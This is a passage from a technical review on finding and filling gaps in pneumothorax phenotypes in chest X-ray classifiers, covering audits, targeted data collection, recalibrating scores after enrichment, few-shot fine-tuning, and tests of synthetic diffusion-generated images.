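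Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) make a similar argument about image quality in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*. A network learns to ignore variation that does not help it predict the label, so its embedding may have lost the differences that cause errors. They therefore grouped images by sharpness and texture instead of by embedding, using the balance between coarse and fine detail. The AUROC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and label mix, in some cases nearly twice as much.

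The study did not test pneumothorax, and that experiment pooled images from four hospital datasets, so some of the groups may have been hospitals. But separate tests on each outside hospital also found groups with poor results. The method seems better suited to finding problems with scanners and image processing than to finding missing phenotypes, because a patient's position or the location of the air does not necessarily change an image's texture.

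Small groups are also hard to find. The 2020 study ignored clusters with 100 images or fewer, and Halimi and colleagues merged all clusters with fewer than ten into one. In the invented grid of the previous section, nine training patients were lying down, had no drain, and had a small pneumothorax away from the top of the chest. Either rule would hide them, even if the embedding separated them perfectly. The test set had no such patients, so there would be no errors to review and no images to cluster.

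A developer can look for phenotypes missing from the training data only by bringing in images from elsewhere. Konz and colleagues flag unfamiliar images by measuring how far each image's embedding lies from the average of a reference set. A hospital could use the training data as the reference, check its recent X-rays this way, and have a radiologist look at the most distant ones. This should pick out images from an unfamiliar scanner or with an unusual device, but it would probably miss a walled-off pocket of air in an upright patient whose chest is otherwise ordinary, because most of that image looks like thousands in the training set.

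## Adding the missing cases: targeted collection and synthetic images

When an audit finds too few examples of a phenotype, a developer can collect more real cases or generate synthetic ones. Either step can also test whether the shortage causes the misses, as described earlier, provided the developer changes nothing else and measures sensitivity on real images of the phenotype. Few published experiments meet these conditions, and most report only an average over all cases of a finding.

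### Searching for real cases

Targeted collection usually means searching radiology reports for a keyword. For *Automated segmentation and diagnosis of pneumothorax on chest X-rays*, researchers searched one hospital's archive for "pneumothorax" and used the reports to sort the results into 5,566 images with the finding and 5,485 without. Three medical students then outlined each pneumothorax, and an experienced radiologist corrected their work.

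Searches also return many unusable images. *Automated Radiology Alert System for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* describes a search of seven years of reports and urgent alerts that found 2,090 X-rays, of which 570 were discarded for reasons such as poor image quality or the absence of a pneumothorax. Suppose the remaining 1,520 had the same mix as the invented training grid, in which nine of 1,000 entries were small, untreated pneumothoraces away from the top of the chest in patients lying down. The search would have found about 14 of these, and at that rate the hospital would need more than 25 years to collect 50.

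A search of X-ray reports also misses every pneumothorax that the radiologist overlooked, and these are the cases most needed for training. Searching CT reports and then retrieving X-rays taken within a few hours of each scan avoids this problem. But such pairs are scarce even at a large hospital like the one in Tokyo, so a training set would need pairs from several hospitals, each of which should also supply healthy images from the same wards.

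Detailed annotation makes the collected cases more useful. *Curation of the CANDID-PTX Dataset with Free-Text Reports* (Feng, Azzollini and colleagues, 2025) describes a pneumothorax dataset drawn from 295,613 X-rays of patients over 16 at Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. Annotators outlined pneumothoraces, acute rib fractures and chest drains, so a developer can estimate the size of each pneumothorax and separate treated from untreated patients without relying on a network to find the drains. Feng and colleagues warn that software trained on these images may work less well elsewhere because they all come from one hospital.

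A model can also help choose which images radiologists should label. In uncertainty sampling, the model scores an unlabelled archive, and radiologists label the images with scores closest to 50%, because labelling images the model already classifies confidently is less likely to improve it. This works for borderline cases but not for the worst misses. If the model gives a small pneumothorax a score of 2%, the same as thousands of healthy lungs, the image won't be selected for labelling. A more direct approach is to select low-scoring X-rays from patients whose CT shows a pneumothorax.

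### Correcting scores after enrichment

Enrichment means adding cases of a finding until it is more common than in practice. It gives the network more to learn from but makes its scores too high for ordinary patients. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* collected 1,526 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 4,587 without, all of patients lying down. The odds that an X-ray shows a pneumothorax are about 1 to 3 in that collection, compared with 1 to 49 on a ward where 2% of X-rays show one.

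The developer can correct each score by converting it to odds and multiplying by the ratio of the two starting odds:

corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds on the ward / odds in the training set)

Here the ratio is (1/49) / (1/3), or about 0.061. A score of 0.60 means odds of 1.5, and multiplying by the ratio gives odds of 0.092, or a probability of 8.4%.

| Score from the enriched network | Odds | Corrected odds | Corrected probability |
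|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.026 | 2.6% |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.092 | 8.4% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.55 | 36% |
| 0.97 | 32 | 1.98 | 66% |

If the ward wants an alert whenever the probability exceeds 5%, the threshold on the original scores should be about 0.46. Precision measured on an enriched test set also overestimates precision on the ward.

The formula is correct only if enrichment changed nothing except the balance between images with and without the finding. Targeted collection usually changes the mix of phenotypes too. Suppose small pneumothoraces are a fifth of the ward's cases but three fifths of the cases in the training set. The correct ratio is then 0.020 for small pneumothoraces and 0.122 for large ones, so using 0.061 for both makes the corrected odds three times too high for small cases and half as high as they should be for large ones. Enriching the images without the finding causes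 a similar problem. Ho and colleagues searched reports for "skin fold" as well as "pneumothorax" to make their reader test harder, so the false-alarm rate on that test would overstate the rate in ordinary practice.

The developer also has to estimate the ward's prevalence. Four pneumothoraces in a sample of 200 X-rays give an estimate of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 5.0%.

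### Adding a few examples to a pretrained network

A network that has already learned to detect other findings may need only a few hundred examples of a new one. Bhat, Georgescu and colleagues (2026), in *Example-based Robust Abnormality Detection with Minimal Annotations using Exemplar Med-DETR*, tested this with a detector that draws boxes around abnormalities. They first trained it on a private collection without the annotations for pneumothorax, pleural effusion or lung lesions. They then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on 200 images with a pneumothorax and 800 without.

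On 412 test images, 146 of them with a pneumothorax, the AUROC was 0.957. The same detector trained on all 1,868 pneumothorax images reached 0.980. The team also varied the number of examples. The last column shows sensitivity when the detector drew an average of one false box per four images:

| Pneumothorax images used | AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.914 | 67.9% |
| 100 | 0.951 | 82.3% |
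| 200 | 0.957 | 88.5% |
| 400 | 0.964 | 89.7% |
| 1,868 | 0.980 | 91.5% |

Most of the gain came from the first 200 images. When training on only 50 images, the researchers also collected the detector's false alarms on those images and labelled them as background, which raised sensitivity from 67.9% to 75.3%. This suggests that well-chosen healthy examples can help too.

The model trained on the small set did worse on patients from outside the original hospitals. On VinDr-CXR, its AUROC was 0.909, compared with 0.965 for the model trained on the full set, a gap more than twice as large as on the team's own images. The 200 examples may have covered the common appearances at the original hospitals but too few of those seen elsewhere, though VinDr-CXR has only 18 test cases. Bhat and colleagues chose their examples at random and suggest that this may not suit findings as varied as pneumothorax.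 They did not report results by pneumothorax size, so 200 images could be enough to detect large ones but too few for small ones.

Enlarging a dataset as a whole may not help a scarce class at all. In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (Liang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), average precision for the rare solid lesions stayed close to zero as the training data increased from 5% to 100% of the available scans.

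Some developers rely on broad training instead and add no cases from the hospital where they test. Ranjit, Porya and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-X*, trained a chest X-ray model on about 5 million examples drawn from public datasets, including CANDID-PTX. They tested it on 1,047 X-rays from a cardiac intensive care unit in India, looking for five uncommon problems. The last column, calculated from the published likelihood ratios and case counts, shows how often an alert would be right:

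| Finding | Positive images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free air in the abdomen | 27 | 89% | 94% | 28% |
| Heart and central vessels pushed to one side | 30 | 83% | 86% | 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 54 | 83% | 75% | 15% |
| Misplaced tube or line | 38 | 66% | 77% | 12% |
| Fracture | 37 | 62% | 64% | 6% |

The rarest finding had the best results, while pneumothorax produced many false alarms even though the training data included two collections made specifically for it. Ranjit and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same images they used for testing, but the figures rechecked on separate images changed by at most four percentage points. The 83% for pneumothorax has a 95% confidence interval from about 71% to 91%. The study gives a useful baseline, but it cannot show whether local examples would have reduced the false alarms, because the team did not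 add cases from the Indian hospital.

### How programs generate X-rays

Most recent generators are diffusion models. In training, the developer adds random noise to real X-rays and a network learns to remove it, using each X-ray's radiology report as a guide. To create an image, the program starts with pure noise and removes it step by step to match a prompt such as "small pneumothorax at the top of the left lung". Other programs edit a real X-ray, adding or removing a finding while leaving the ribs and heart mostly unchanged. Some also accept an outline, or mask, that sets the position and shape of the finding.

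A synthetic X-ray takes its label from the prompt, but the image may not match it. In *Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026) asked two radiologists to check 100 edited X-rays. The radiologists judged 94% and 88% of the images to be real, but fully agreed with the intended findings in only 61% and 59%, and disagreed in 17% and 20%. A realistic image can therefore still add a wrong label to the training set. *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025) describes a similar check by three radiologists, but pneumothorax was not among the four findings it covered.

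### Tests on real X-rays

In early experiments, synthetic images helped most when real ones were scarce. In *RoentGen* (2022), adding 1,100 synthetic X-rays to an equal number of real ones raised the average AUROC by 0.04, while adding 5,500 helped less. In *Synthetically Enhanced* (2023), the AUROC for pneumothorax rose from 0.786 to 0.817 when researchers doubled the training set with synthetic images, and to 0.825 when they quadrupled it. In *Evaluating and Improving the Effectiveness of Synthetic Chest X-Rays* (2024), adding synthetic images raised the average F1 score from 0.010 to 0.154 when 1% of the real images were available, but only from 0.310 to 0.354 when all of them were.

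The largest recent experiment is by Ji, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography*. They trained a generator called ChexGen on about 960,000 X-rays from eight public datasets, then added twice as many synthetic images as real ones to several training sets. All the tests below used real X-rays:

| Test | Real images only | Real and synthetic |
|---|---|---|
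| Average of 14 labels, MIMIC-CXR (AUROC) | 0.780 | 0.801 |
| Enlarged mediastinum, MIMIC-CXR (AUROC) | 0.529 | 0.623 |
| Lung lesion, MIMIC-CXR (AUROC) | 0.674 | 0.708 |
| Average of six findings, VinDr-CXR (AUROC) | 0.708 | 0.734 |
| Outlining pneumothorax, SIIM-ACR (Dice) | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Outlining pneumothorax, CANDID-PTX (Dice) | 0.28 | 0.36 |

The SIIM-ACR images come from ChestX-ray14, one of the generator's eight sources, so the generator may have trained on some of the test images. The gain was the same on CANDID-PTX, which was not one of those sources, so the overlap is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

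Part of the benefit may come from the real images used to train the generator. These came from eight datasets, while the comparison classifier for the MIMIC-CXR test was trained on that dataset alone, so the synthetic images could have passed on some of what the generator learned from the other seven. The same caveat applies to the team's most striking pneumothorax result. With 1% of the real training images, the AUROC was 0.713 for a network pretrained on everyday photographs and 0.888 for one pretrained on synthetic X-rays. A fairer comparison would use a network pretrained on the 960,000 real X-rays. Ji and colleagues also found that gains began to level off once the synthetic images exceeded twice the number of real ones, and they say that the method still needs testing on rare conditions.

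*Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (2026) addresses scarce findings more directly by adapting a generator with about 50 real ChestX-ray14 images of one rare finding. Adding a moderate number of synthetic images improved the classifier's F1 score on real test images, with diminishing returns from larger numbers. Without synthetic images, the classifier had a sensitivity of only 0.130 but an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.846. It already ranked true cases well but scored most of them below the threshold, so lowering the threshold would probably have achieved some of the same gain.

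Rafferty and colleagues targeted missing combinations of findings by editing real MIMIC-CXR images to add a second finding, remove an existing one or change how a finding appeared. They then continued training seven networks on 10,000 of the edited images. On 4,008 real X-rays, the area under the precision-recall curve rose by 0.026 to 0.110 in six networks, but the AUROC fell by 0.007 to 0.010 in six. The networks had probably moved some true cases to the top of the ranking and others further down. This trade-off would be harmful for small pneumothoraces, which already tend to score low.

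This experiment is a weak test of whether the missing combinations had caused errors. The team retrained only the final layer of each network, so the networks could not learn new visual features, and reported only averages across findings. It also did not give the networks the same extra training on real images for comparison. An earlier method that generated whole new images from altered reports, without preserving the patient's anatomy, lowered every score in all seven networks.

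Synthetic data can also make results slightly worse. In *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026), researchers trained classifiers to detect blood clots in the lungs on CT. Classifiers trained on synthetic images, or on a mix of real and synthetic ones, had slightly but significantly lower AUROCs than those trained on real images alone.

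### Can a generator supply what it never saw?

A generator's output depends only on its training images, its prompt and random noise. If no training image shows a walled-off pocket of air in an upright patient, the generator has no example to learn from. It can still produce a thousand images when prompted for one, but they may not resemble the real finding, and a classifier trained on them will learn any errors they contain.

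Supporters of synthetic data reply that a generator can combine features it has seen separately. For example, a dataset may have many X-rays of small pneumothoraces with a drain, few of small pneumothoraces without one, and many of patients with no drain. An editing program could remove the drain from an X-ray of a treated patient, producing an untreated case with a realistic pneumothorax. The edited image adds no information about pneumothorax, but it breaks the link between the drain and the label, which the network needs in order to learn to detect pneumothorax without relying on the drain.

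This argument works only when the features do not change each other's appearance. A drain is a separate object, so removing it leaves the rest of the image almost unchanged, but patient position changes how the pneumothorax itself looks. Copying the white line from an upright patient into an X-ray of a patient lying down would create an appearance that is uncommon in real patients, and the network would still have no examples of the indirect signs. Rare combinations of pneumothorax size and drain are therefore good candidates for synthetic images, while an unfamiliar position requires real cases.

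CT could supply some of the missing information. A computer can simulate an X-ray of a small pneumothorax by adding up the absorption along each beam path through a CT scan. Patients usually lie on their backs for CT, so the simulated X-ray would show the air where it was in a real patient in that position. The simulation would still need realistic noise and scatter, and some pneumothoraces would be invisible on it, as they are on real X-rays.

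Generated images also have a distinctive texture, so adding generated pneumothoraces without generated healthy chests creates the same kind of shortcut as taking all the positive cases from another hospital. Passing healthy X-rays through the same program reduces this risk.

### Small pneumothoraces

No published experiment appears to have added small pneumothoraces, real or synthetic, to a training set and reported the change in sensitivity by size. Some collections have been built to detect larger, more urgent pneumothoraces instead. For *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, radiologists read 13,292 X-rays, 3,107 of which showed a pneumothorax. Wang and colleagues' portable-image study had nearly equal numbers of small, medium and large cases but did not vary those numbers.

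The closest work is *Curriculum Learning with Synthetic Data for Enhanced Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2025), in which researchers trained a diffusion model to paint healthy lung over real nodules. They isolated each nodule by comparing the images before and after, and could then insert it into a normal X-ray at a chosen size and brightness. They made 11,206 such images, mainly to make up for a shortage of small nodules, and trained a detector on the synthetic and real images, ordered by difficulty. Comparing the whole procedure with ordinary training cannot separate the effect of the added nodules from that of the training order.

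Ji's mask-guided generator could do something similar for pneumothorax, using narrow masks to produce the small cases and wide masks to produce the comparison set. The published study measured how well networks outlined pneumothoraces on average but did not report sensitivity by size.

The generator may also reproduce the faintest signs poorly. ChexGen produces images 512 pixels wide, so each pixel covers about 0.7 mm of a typical chest X-ray. Diffusion models of this kind commonly compress each block of 8 × 8 pixels before adding or removing noise, and one block would cover about 5.6 mm. This is wider than some small pneumothoraces and much wider than the pleural line, so the generator could blur the line or leave it out. Radiologists would need to check that the generated images show the small pneumothorax before anyone used them for training, because an image labelled positive with no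 visible air would have the same kind of labelling error that is already common in real datasets.
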